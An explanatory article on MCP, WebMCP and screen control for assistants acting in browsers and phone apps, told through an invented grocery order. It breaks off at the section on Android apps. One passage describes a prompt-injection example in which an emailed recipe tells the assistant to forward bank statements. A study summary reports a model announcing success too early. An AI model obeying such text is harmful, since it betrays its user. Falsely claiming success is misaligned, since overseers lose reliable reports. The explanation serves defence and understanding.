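# Using the Model Context Protocol to let AI assistants act in browsers and mobile apps for non-technical users

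## What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how an AI application finds and uses the functions and data that other software offers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and most large AI companies have since built it into their assistants. An assistant that supports MCP can search a mailbox, fill a supermarket basket or book a delivery if the mail service and the supermarket each have a small program that exchanges MCP messages with it. Users do not need to know that the protocol exists. They see a chat window or a browser, a button for connecting an account, and perhaps a question before the assistant spends their money.

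MCP standardises little beyond the messages between an assistant and other software. It has no built-in commands for clicking on a web page or tapping a phone screen, though a developer can write an MCP program that does either. Browsers and phones are also gaining their own interfaces for assistants, such as WebMCP, a draft specification that lets an open web page offer functions directly to an assistant. Anyone who sets up an assistant for non-technical users therefore has to know which safeguards come from the protocol and which depend on the browser, the phone or the company behind the assistant.

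### The problem of separate integrations

A language model by itself only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the assistant therefore suggests steps that the user has to carry out, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. The model doesn't receive the result of each step, so it guesses, and the user has to check its guesses as well as do the work.

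The obvious remedy is to let the model call other software directly. OpenAI offered ways of doing this in 2023, but they required connectors built for one vendor's products. A mail company that wanted to work with four assistants had to write four connectors, and M assistants and N services needed up to M × N separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service implements the standard once, for a total of M + N implementations. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives the example of three assistants and three services, where nine custom connections shrink to six. The saving is larger with ten assistants and two hundred services, which need 210 implementations instead of up to 2,000.

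The arithmetic applies only to the connections. Two supermarkets that both support MCP may still offer different functions under different names, with different rules about substitutions and delivery. Nobody has written code in advance to reconcile these differences, so the model has to work them out from the descriptions each supermarket supplies.

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar problem for programming tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it mainly as a way to reach data in business systems and development tools. The first release came with ready-made programs for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few others, including Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser. Users ran these programs on their own computers through the Claude Desktop app, which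 suited programmers far better than other users. MCP later added support for programs running on a company's own machines, which made it possible to add a service by signing in.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would too. By the end of the year, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and several programming tools supported it. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together, and its highest-paying members included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

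The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. The maintainers wrote of the move, "For MCP little changes" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They include Soria Parra of Anthropic and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, so the companies that make the assistants still have a strong influence on how the standard is written. The foundation's ownership mostly guards against the narrower risk that one of these companies might close the standard or change it to suit its own products.

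### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a browser. It runs the model or sends text to one running elsewhere, and it decides what the model may do. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, makes the host responsible for connection permissions, security policies and the user's consent.

A server is the program that offers functions and data to the host. It can run in a data centre or on the user's own laptop. In consumer assistants, a server that a user can add by signing in is usually called a connector. The client is a component inside the host that exchanges messages with exactly one server. A host connected to a mail service and a supermarket runs two clients, which the user never sees.

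A tool is a named function with a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the information the function needs. For example, a tool could add products to a basket. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines two other things a server can offer. A resource is data for the assistant to read, such as the supermarket's allergen list. A prompt, in the protocol's sense, is a reusable template for instructions, such as instructions for planning a week's meals. Tools matter most for delegated tasks because the model uses them to change things outside the conversation.

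The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs, without seeing into other servers. The supermarket therefore has no direct view of the user's mail. However, information can still pass between servers through the model, which reads material from all of them. Whatever the model writes into a tool's arguments goes to the server that offers the tool. If it copies a private paragraph from an email into a product search, the supermarket receives that paragraph. The specification therefore advises clients to show users the inputs before sending a call.

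### One task in eight calls

An invented example shows the parts at work. A user asks an assistant to order the ingredients for the recipe that a friend, Priya, sent by email, from the user's usual supermarket, for under £40. The user has already connected a mail account and a supermarket account. If everything goes smoothly, the model makes eight calls:

| Call | Server | What the model supplies | What comes back |
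|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search mail | Mail | "Priya", "recipe" | Matching messages |
| 2. Read mail | Mail | One message's ID | The text of the recipe |
| 3. Create basket | Supermarket | Nothing | A basket ID |
| 4. Search products | Supermarket | The list of ingredients | Products, pack sizes and prices |
| 5. Add items | Supermarket | The basket ID and product codes | The new total |
| 6. List delivery slots | Supermarket | The basket ID | Times and delivery charges |
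| 7. Reserve slot | Supermarket | The basket ID and a slot | A reservation |
| 8. Check out | Supermarket | The basket ID | An order number and the amount charged |

The assistant acts here as an agent, meaning a model that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a user's goal, reading each result before the next step. The host first gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with either text for the user or the name of a tool and some arguments. If it names a tool, the host decides whether to allow the call. If the host allows the call, the client sends it to the server, which runs the tool and returns a result. The host adds that result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. The loop runs until the model writes a final answer or the host or user stops it.

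The model chooses the eight calls as it works rather than following a script. If the supermarket has run out of butter, the model may search for margarine, which adds a ninth call. This freedom makes the agent useful with a supermarket it has never dealt with, but it also makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict in detail.

The £40 limit is missing from the table. It is in the conversation, which the host holds and the supermarket cannot read, so the model has to keep checking the total against the limit. The supermarket's developers could give the checkout tool an argument for a maximum price, and the server could then refuse any order above it. MCP allows such an argument but does not require one. It also does not specify whether the delivery charge counts towards the £40, which the user may not have thought about.

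Call 2 brings in text that someone other than the user wrote, which exposes the assistant to prompt injection, the main security problem of agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as parts of the same text, and nothing reliably separates instructions from material to read. For example, an attacker could add a line at the bottom of the recipe telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The attack would succeed if the assistant forwarded them.

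### What the client and the server exchange

All MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for asking another program to run a function. JSON is a plain-text format for labelled values. Each request contains an ID, the name of a method and some parameters, and the response repeats the ID so the client can match the two.

Before it can use any tools, the client has to learn what they are, so it sends each server a `tools/list` request. The supermarket's server might return this, cut down to one of its six tools:

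```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "add_items",
      "title": "Add items to basket",
      "description": "Add products to a basket. Returns the new total.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "basket_id": { "type": "string" },
          "products": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
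        },
        "required": ["basket_id", "products"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The supermarket's developers wrote the name, description and schema, which the model uses to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. The title is for the host to show to people. The last two fields are for the client, which may keep this list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) before requesting it again. The host combines this list with the mail server's, so the model chooses from a single collection.

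When the model decides to put flour, eggs and butter in the basket, the client sends this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 5,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_items",
    "arguments": {
      "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3",
      "products": ["flour-1kg", "eggs-6", "butter-250g"]
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
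    }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool's name and arguments. The client added the rest, including the `_meta` block, which gives the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports. The only feature listed in the example is elicitation, which lets a server ask the user to confirm something or supply missing information during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant chapter of the specification, requires the supermarket's server to validate the arguments and control access before it acts on the message.

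The server then returns a result, which the host normally passes to the model. A result can contain text, structured data with labelled fields, or both. The Model Context Protocol maintainers conceded in their August 2026 roadmap that a developer cannot know which form a given client will pass to the model. If the supermarket puts the basket's total only in the structured data, one assistant may receive it and another may not. The maintainers plan to settle on one clear rule.

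A tool call can fail in two ways. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom do much about. If the request is valid but the tool fails to carry it out, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation. For example, if the explanation is "That delivery slot has gone", the model can list the slots again. The quality of these messages depends entirely on the server's developers, and the model can recover much more easily from a clear message than from "Error 500".

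### Requests that stand on their own

The version number in the example is a date. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers published the fifth release of the specification, which changed how a client and a server keep track of each other. Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client began with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version and their capabilities. A remote server could then issue a session number for the client to attach to every later request. A large supermarket that used session numbers and ran its server on many machines would have had to send each user back to the machine that opened the session, or make all the machines share a record of sessions.

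The new version has no handshake and no session. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to carry what the server needs to process it, and forbids servers from relying on earlier requests for context. Engineers call such a protocol stateless. Any of a server's machines can now handle any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers' release announcement. A client can still ask about a server's capabilities in advance with a `server/discover` request, but doesn't have to.

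A shopping basket has to persist from one request to the next, so the server gives it an explicit handle, the `basket_id` in the example. Call 3 creates the basket and returns `bsk_a1b2c3`. The server stores the contents under that handle, and the model includes it in each later call. In the protocol, the handle is ordinary text.

Suppose one of the supermarket's machines restarts between call 4 and call 5. Because the basket is stored in a shared database under its own name, another machine can process call 5 and the order continues. The user would have lost the basket if it had been stored in the first machine's memory as part of a session. The handle also remains in the conversation, so a user who stops for lunch can return to the same basket if the host has kept the conversation and the supermarket has kept the basket. Separate baskets for the recipe and the weekly shop have different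 names, so they need not get mixed up.

In announcing the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol maintainers also argued that the model benefits from seeing the handle, because it can pass handles between tools and reason about them in ways that hidden session data never allowed. They gave no measurements, so this claim rests on practical experience rather than testing.

The design moves some of the risk elsewhere. The model must now carry the handle forward, and if it loses or miscopies the name, the next call fails. The specification advises developers to return an error that explains the problem, so that the model can create a new basket, and to state in the tool's description how long baskets last. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, points out that developers must now give every handle an owner, a lifetime and a way of being cleaned up, since no session will time out and do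 it for them. The server must also check on every call that the basket belongs to the account making the request, so that nobody can open another person's basket just by knowing its name.

Lost replies are harder to handle. The previous version let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of that feature, so the client must now send the request again under a new ID if the response breaks off. This is harmless for a product search. For call 8, however, the supermarket could take the payment, the confirmation could be lost, and the client could ask to check out a second time. The two attempts have different request IDs but the same `basket_id`, which the server can use to check whether it has already sold the basket and, if so, return the original order number. Without this check, the server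 may charge the user twice, because MCP's message format does not prevent duplicate payments.

Elicitation also had to change. A server used to hold a connection open while it waited for the user's answer. It now returns an unfinished result with its questions attached, and the client repeats the original call with the answers. The example in the May announcement of the release candidate marked such a result `inputRequired`, but the final release uses `input_required`. A client must treat any marker it does not recognise as invalid, so a server built from the May example would fail when it tried to ask the user something.

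The July release is still the current one. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, the maintainers set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next release, having earlier aimed for December (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Older software is still in use, and Kearns warns developers not to assume that an installed copy of the MCP code library uses the new version without an upgrade or a change of settings. An assistant may well use the new version with the mail service and the old one with the supermarket, and the user may see no difference on screen.

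### How widely developers use it

In December 2025, MCP's maintainers counted over 97 million downloads a month of its software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026, they put the number at close to half a billion a month for the four main kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day as the July figure, gave a more cautious count of over 400 million. It also reported that Claude's connectors directory had over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day.

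A download is one computer fetching a code library. Automated tests at a software company can fetch the same library hundreds of times a day, while an assistant with millions of users may need only a few copies. The growth in downloads shows that programmers are building with MCP, but it is very weak evidence of how many people have given a task to an assistant or how those tasks turned out. Server counts have a similar weakness, because a published server may have no users. In December 2025 the maintainers reported 10,000 "active" servers, while the foundation, on the same day, reported more than 10,000 "published" ones.

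Claude's directory is closer to what ordinary users see, because it lists services people can connect without writing code. But it is only one company's list, and its total counts consumer services such as supermarkets together with technical ones such as database tools. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, published a rarer measure of actual use when the July release came out. It said agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, but its customers are software engineers. None of these figures measures how often agents complete tasks correctly for people with no technical training.

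### What the protocol leaves open

MCP standardises the format of a tool's description but cannot ensure that the description is true. A server could describe `add_items` as adding products to a basket and also sign the user up for a subscription, and every message would still be valid. The specification directs clients to distrust a server's labels for its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server itself. The protocol also does not verify the names that clients and servers give themselves, so a program can call itself "Supermarket" without belonging to one, and the specification advises against using these names for security decisions. Confidence in a tool has to come from knowing who runs the server and from whatever checks the host's maker carried out before listing it.

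The model may also choose the wrong tool even when none of the tools is malicious. It picks a tool by name, description and schema. Kearns reports a case from GitHub, the code-hosting company, in which an automated job that only had to scan local files called a tool for searching code repositories 342 times in one run. Those calls made up 58% of the total and contributed nothing. This was an extreme case from programming, and the harm was waste, but the maintainers accept in their August roadmap that tool selection tends to get worse as the list of tools grows. They have begun work on letting a server show a few tools first and reveal others as the conversation narrows.

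In the meantime, Kearns advises offering few tools and keeping each one narrow. In his shopping cart example, a single `manage_cart` tool that creates, edits, empties and checks out a cart is harder for a model to use correctly than four separate tools. It is also harder to supervise, because the tool's name is the same whether the assistant is adding flour or paying. To allow the first freely but stop the second, the host would have to inspect the arguments of each call and interpret them for that particular supermarket.

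Consent is the remaining gap. In the specification, a capitalised MUST marks an obligation and a capitalised SHOULD marks a strong recommendation. Under the tools chapter, there SHOULD always be a human able to refuse a call, and applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. A draft of the specification's opening page went further, stating that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but its "must" was in lower case, which by the page's own rule gives it no special force. According to the same page, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The Model Context Protocol maintainers leave the consent screens to whoever builds the host. One host might ask the user before each of the eight calls, another might ask only before the checkout, and a third might pay for the groceries without asking. The supermarket's server would receive the same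 `tools/call` message from each of them.

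## Choosing how the assistant acts on a website

The eight calls that ordered Priya's ingredients required an MCP server at the supermarket and a user who had connected it. Many shops have no such server, but the assistant can still fill a basket through the website. Some pages offer functions of their own through WebMCP. On any other page the assistant can fall back on screen control, which means reading the screen or the page's structure and then clicking and typing as a person would. A separate MCP server can supply the clicking and typing, or the assistant's maker can build it in without MCP. That makes four routes to the same order:

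| Route | What the model sees | Whose login | What the user can watch | What the site must build | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Tool descriptions and results | The account the user connected | Whatever the chat displays about each call | An MCP server | No tool fits the request, or the model picks the wrong one |
| WebMCP | The open page's tools and their results | The user's session in that tab | The page, if the tools update it | Tools on each page that needs them | The page has no tools, or they disappear when the page changes |
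| Browser-control MCP server | A text outline of the page, sometimes screenshots | The account open in the browser it controls | The browser window, if it is visible | Nothing | The model misreads the page or clicks the wrong control |
| Screen control without MCP | Screenshots, page structure or both | The account open in the browser it uses | The window, or selected screenshots from a remote browser | Nothing | Wrong clicks, or a sign-in page that stops the task |

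Login requirements cause the most surprises for ordinary users because ChatGPT can work in several browsers that don't share cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser inside the app keeps its own state, so a user who has already signed in to the supermarket in Chrome may have to sign in again. An extension lets ChatGPT work in the user's existing Chrome profile instead, with its open tabs and sessions. The cloud browser runs remotely and can continue in the background, but it stops if a website requires sign-in. For example, it could compare flour prices across shops but then have to stop at the supermarket's login page. OpenAI advises people using the cloud browser to choose a connected app whenever one can do the task directly.

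A connector shows the user the least of any route. The basket is stored on the supermarket's servers, and the user sees only what the assistant displays about it. The other routes normally include a page where the user can notice a mistake, such as six kilos of flour in the basket. This matters more for people who wouldn't think to open a list of tool calls and read the arguments.

### Servers that control a browser

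A browser-control server is an ordinary MCP server whose tools click, type and read pages. One widely used example comes from Playwright, Microsoft's software for testing websites. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a comparison of web, terminal and hybrid agents, lists the 21 tools its web agents received from the Playwright server. They include `browser_navigate`, `browser_click`, `browser_type`, `browser_fill_form` and `browser_snapshot`, which returns a text outline of the page. Other tools let the model point the mouse at screen coordinates, but a developer has to switch them on.

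The supermarket's own `add_items` tool puts flour, eggs and butter in the basket with one call. Through Playwright, the model takes a snapshot to find the search box, types "flour", takes another snapshot to read the results and clicks a button. It then repeats these steps for the eggs and butter. If a cookie pop-up covers the page, the model has to deal with that too.

Each call also gives the host less information about what the model is doing. Kearns's objection to a single `manage_cart` tool applies even more strongly to `browser_click`, because the arguments of a click identify a button on the page but may give no indication of what the button does. The model uses the same tool to add flour and to pay.

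These servers are meant for programmers. Playwright's server suits testers and developers who are building agents. Google's Chrome DevTools server lets coding assistants use the browser's debugging tools to inspect errors, network traffic and loading times. Apple also aims the server in Safari 27 at web developers, rather than at Safari users who want an assistant to shop for them.

A company could still build one of these servers into a consumer product and hide the installation from the user. It would have to supply its own consent screens and decide which tools to remove. Playwright's tools include `browser_evaluate` and `browser_run_code`, which run code instead of pressing buttons, and a grocery assistant probably wouldn't need either.

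### How a web page offers a tool

WebMCP lets the supermarket's web developers describe a page's functions to the agent directly, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from buttons and labels. Developers can do this by annotating an HTML form or by writing JavaScript. A form for reserving a delivery slot might look like this:

```html
<form toolname="reserve_slot"
      tooldescription="Reserve a delivery slot for the current basket."
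      action="/delivery">
  <label for="slot">Delivery time</label>
  <select id="slot" name="slot" required>
    <option value="sat-10">Saturday 10:00 to 11:00, £3.50</option>
    <option value="sat-18">Saturday 18:00 to 19:00, £1.50</option>
  </select>
  <button type="submit">Reserve</button>
</form>
```

The attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription` turn this otherwise ordinary form into a tool. The browser works out the tool's input schema from the form's fields. Here the schema has one required value, `slot`, which must be one of the two listed times. The browser uses the label "Delivery time" as the value's description.

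According to *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), when an agent calls such a tool, the browser brings the form into focus and fills it in while the user watches. By default, the user then has to press the button to submit it. Developers can add the `toolautosubmit` attribute to make the form submit automatically. The supermarket's developers therefore decide whether the page itself leaves the last step to the user, though the assistant may separately ask for confirmation.

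JavaScript suits actions that have no convenient form. Adding several products at once could look like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_items",
  description: "Add products to the basket. Returns the new total.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      products: { type: "array", items: { type: "string" } }
    },
    required: ["products"]
  },
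  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: false },
  execute: async ({ products }) => {
    const basket = await addToBasket(products);
    return `New total: £${basket.total}`;
  }
});
```

The name, description and schema have the same form as in the MCP server's version of `add_items`. The `basket_id` is gone because the page's code can already identify the user's basket. `execute` is new and contains the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. Here it calls `addToBasket`, which stands for whatever function the supermarket's own "Add" button uses.

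The annotations are hints for the browser and the agent. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing and `consequentialHint` for actions such as booking a flight or transferring money. The browser or agent may insist on asking the user before a consequential action. These hints come from the website's developers, so they deserve the same caution as the labels on an MCP server's tools.

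Once the page has registered its tools, an agent in a browser extension can find them by calling `document.modelContext.getTools()`, which returns the current list with descriptions and schemas. If the page registers its tools a second or two after it loads, an agent that checks too early finds none and may start clicking instead. From Chrome 160, a page can tell agents to wait up to ten seconds for it to finish registering them.

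The model then chooses a tool and supplies arguments, as it would with MCP. The agent hands both to the browser, which checks that the agent may use the tool and runs the page's code. Because the code runs inside the page, it works with the user's existing session. On the supermarket's site, the user's saved address and loyalty prices apply as if the user had pressed "Add". The browser then returns the result to the agent. If the call causes a new page to load, the agent may receive `null` instead of a result and then has to read the new page to learn whether the action worked.

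The browser has some control because it sits between the page and the assistant. A frame embedded from another site cannot register tools unless the page grants permission. Payment forms are often in such frames, and ChatGPT currently ignores tools that only embedded content provides. An assistant may therefore have tools for handling the basket but none for entering the card number, which is probably a good point for the user to take over anyway.

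OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a grey arrow that appears in the address bar when a page has tools and turns blue while ChatGPT is using one. Selecting the arrow shows what each tool does and whether it can make changes. The user doesn't have to install or connect anything. ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website and again before a purchase.

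Google (2026) presents visibility as one of WebMCP's advantages, because the tools run on a page that the user can see. But whether the user sees what a tool does depends on how the site's developers write it, since a function can send a request in the background without changing the screen. OpenAI also warns that site tools may offer functions that the visible page lacks and create new openings for prompt injection. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, avoids some of these problems by having its basket tools call the same functions as the rest of the shop. If a shop opens a basket panel whenever a customer adds an item, the panel also opens when the agent adds one.

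### Why WebMCP is not MCP over a network

The names MCP and WebMCP are easy to confuse. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, compares a page with tools to an MCP server that runs in the browser instead of in a data centre. The comparison is accurate for the tools, but the communication is different.

A WebMCP page has no server address where an MCP client could send `tools/list` and `tools/call` messages. The page gives its functions to the browser, which may translate them into MCP messages for an agent or present them in its own way. WebMCP also omits parts of MCP that make sense only on a server, such as resources (InfoQ, 2026).

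A chat app that supports MCP connectors cannot use a page's WebMCP tools unless it also has a browser that supports them. Similarly, adding WebMCP to a supermarket's website does not create a connector. The supermarket's web developers can ignore the July 2026 MCP release, because their pages never exchange MCP messages.

The August 2025 paper *webMCP* describes a different design from the browser interface of the same name, so its measurements don't apply to that interface.

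### Draft status and limits

WebMCP is a Draft Community Group Report. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, is developing it with editors from Microsoft and Google. It is neither a W3C standard nor on the official track to become one. Nabors (2026) reports that the group decided only in May 2026 to begin early reviews with W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups (*WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*).

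The group removed two functions from the interface in March and replaced a third a few weeks later. It also moved the whole interface from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`. The specification still used the old name in April, so tutorials from the first half of the year may contain code that no longer works. The April version also left the section on annotated forms and the steps for a tool to request user confirmation as to-dos, so Chrome's developers had to build the forms feature before the specification defined it.

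In June, Google (2026) opened an origin trial for WebMCP in Chrome 149. An origin trial lets a website sign up to use an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time. Nabors gave Chrome 156 as the last version in the trial. Klepper and Beaufort's late November documentation covers features for Chrome 159 and 160, so development has continued. However, a site that joined the trial in the summer should check that its registration still works.

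An unofficial community guide, also called *WebMCP*, reported on 5 November 2026 that Edge had an origin trial of WebMCP from version 150, Brave had experimental support in its Leo assistant, and the ChatGPT desktop app supported it in its built-in browser. Mozilla and Apple were still discussing their positions on it for Firefox and Safari.

An assistant may not use site tools even in a browser that supports them. ChatGPT can call site tools in its own built-in browser but not in Chrome, even though Chrome has the interface. Search Engine Journal reports that the feature works only with certain models and is missing from ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces. A helper who sees the grey arrow on their own computer can't assume that a relative or colleague will see it too.

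More websites already offer tools to assistants than WebMCP's draft status suggests. In August 2026, Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* announced tools on every shop built with Liquid, Shopify's standard template language. Shop owners didn't have to install anything, and some presumably don't know that their shops have these tools.

Even if every browser adopted WebMCP, two limits would remain. First, a page's tools exist only while its code is running, so they disappear when the user closes the tab. A supermarket order that should go in every Friday night, with the laptop shut, therefore needs a connector. Second, an assistant can discover tools only by visiting the page that has them. Users can search a connector directory for supermarkets in advance, but browsers have no equivalent lookup for WebMCP, so the assistant has to open each supermarket's website to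 check for tools.

### What experiments have found

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, ran the test closest to the grocery order. They built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and set 91 tasks, from finding a named processor to completing a purchase. One agent used the shops' web pages, reading the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers also provide to screen readers. Another called MCP tools for searching, filling a basket and checking out. Each agent ran with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and these are averages over the four models:

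| Measure | Web pages | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 57% | 62% |
| F1, all tasks | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| F1, basket and checkout tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| F1, vague product searches | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Model cost per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the agent misses correct products or includes wrong ones. The tools helped most with baskets and checkouts, where the task is clear and the agent has to carry it out accurately. The agent that browsed the pages did slightly better on vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard for working remotely.

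The results for the search tasks are harder to interpret because the two agents used different search engines. The MCP servers matched products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. Some of the overall difference therefore comes from better search and would shrink if the shops improved the search on their websites. This affects the basket and checkout tasks less, though some of those also began with a search.

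On desktop software, how much MCP tools help depends heavily on the model. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 361 tasks in applications such as LibreOffice and VS Code. At every step, the agent could use the mouse and keyboard or call one of 158 MCP tools. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3% of the tasks by screen control alone and 20.4% with tools available. Claude Sonnet 4, which was much better at screen control, rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps, though its average number of steps fell from 24.7 to 20.1. Tools seem to help mainly by making up for poor screen control, but only if the model can use them. Qwen2.5-VL, which was also weak at screen control, gained less than a percentage point with a limit of 50 steps and took longer.

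Jia and colleagues asked o3 to write programs that solved the benchmark's own tasks and turned 72 of the successful ones into tools. Reviewers then removed tools that fitted only one task, but the rest still came partly from people who knew what the agent would have to do. This probably gave them an advantage that a supermarket's tools would lack, because its developers can't see Priya's recipe beforehand.

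The formula for this benchmark's "tool invocation rate" counts tasks that the agent completed and in which it made the expected choice about tools, including using none where none would help. The rate is therefore not the share of tasks in which the agent used tools. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, at 36.3%. It completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it made the expected choice in about five out of six of the tasks it completed.

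Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Screenshots or Tools?* that tools can also make a model perform worse. They tested two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, five times each on 309 tasks from the same benchmark. With tools, the version that reasons before it acts improved from 30.5% to 34.5%, but the version without explicit reasoning fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The second version often ignored the tools or announced success too early, and in two tasks it kept calling tools that didn't exist.

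The better model also rarely called tools. It did so in only 55 tasks, although tools could have helped in 230. Fan and colleagues then used further training to reward tool calls, and the share of spreadsheet tasks with a call rose from 3% to 33%. The model had learned to call tools more often, but not to use them well enough to improve its accuracy on new tasks. Neither version called any tools in the Chrome tasks, so the experiment is evidence about desktop applications, not websites.

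*The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems that give agents tools on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Only WALT finished tasks in fewer steps with its tools than without them. A second system showed little change, and a third needed more steps. WALT offered only a few fairly simple tools per site, which fits Kearns's advice to keep tools few and narrow. A result from Jia and colleagues, whose agents normally saw only the tools for the current application, also fits this advice. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

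None of these experiments tested WebMCP. Google promises higher accuracy from it, but the documentation includes no measurements. The evidence from MCP tools applies to WebMCP only because the two kinds of tool look so similar to the model. The models tested are also old. Current ones click more accurately, which should reduce the advantage of tools, but they may also choose tools better, which should increase it. The case for tools seems strongest for short, well-defined actions such as adding a known product or reserving a slot. It's weak for browsing, where the assistant may do just as well by reading the page.

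### The basket and the checkout

Shopify offers both an MCP server and WebMCP tools for its shops. Its documentation page *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends the server for agents in general, because it lets an agent create and update a checkout wherever the agent runs. The page recommends WebMCP only for agents that are already working in the buyer's browser.

Suppose the supermarket had the same tools. If the user has connected it, the assistant should fill the basket through the connector. This is quick and doesn't require an open page, and a mistake does little harm as long as someone checks the basket before paying. If the user is already on the supermarket's website with half the weekly shop in the basket, the page's own tools make more sense, because they change the basket on the screen. A connector might create a second basket that the user can't see.

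The details of the tools still matter. In Shopify's version, `update_cart` replaces the whole basket, so if the flour and eggs are already there and the model sends only the butter, the flour and eggs disappear. According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, if the shopper has changed the basket since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current contents. This protects a user who adds milk while the assistant is working, but it doesn't stop the model from removing the eggs by leaving them off its list.

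To keep an order within the £40 limit, the assistant has to read the total again at the checkout, after choosing the delivery slot. Shopify describes basket totals as estimates and advises developers to create a checkout when they need final values. An assistant that checks only the basket may see £38.20 and approve an order that costs £41.70 after a £3.50 delivery charge.

At that point the assistant can use a link returned by the server to send the user to the supermarket's checkout page, with everything already filled in. The user sees the products, the delivery time and the final price on a familiar page, and pays there. This adds a few seconds, but the extra step is worth it for someone who has never delegated a purchase.

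An agent working in the user's browser can continue with WebMCP, but it has to fetch a new list of tools because the checkout page registers different ones. `get_checkout` reads the final total, and `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it. There is no tool for cancelling the checkout. Shopify provides no tools for several kinds of checkout, including business orders and checkouts embedded in another page. In those cases, Shopify tells agents to hand over to the buyer, and it asks them not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls themselves.

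If a supermarket's website has neither a connector nor page tools, the assistant has to use screen control. It can still search for the ingredients and fill the basket, preferably in a window the user can see. Mistakes up to this point are easy to correct, but the assistant should stop at the checkout page and let the user check the total and place the order, because a wrong click there may buy the groceries.

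## Choosing how the assistant acts in a phone app

Someone ordering groceries on a phone may well use the supermarket's app instead of its website. A desktop browser extension with the right permission can read and click on pages from many sites, but phone apps are isolated from one another. The ChatGPT app can't read the supermarket app's screen or press its buttons unless the operating system provides a way to do so, and the operating system also controls which assistants may use it.

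This gives the phone's own assistant a large advantage. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* pointed out in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic reach apps mostly through browsers and integrations, without operating-system access. For example, Claude may handle a supermarket's website well on a laptop but be unable to operate the supermarket's app on a phone.

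Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* lists three ways for an assistant to act in an Android app. The app can offer functions to agents on the phone through AppFunctions, its developers can run a remote MCP server, or the preinstalled assistant can operate the app's screen. The developers choose what to offer in the first two, but in the third the assistant works out how to use the app. Apple's equivalent of AppFunctions is App Intents.

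### How an Android app offers a function

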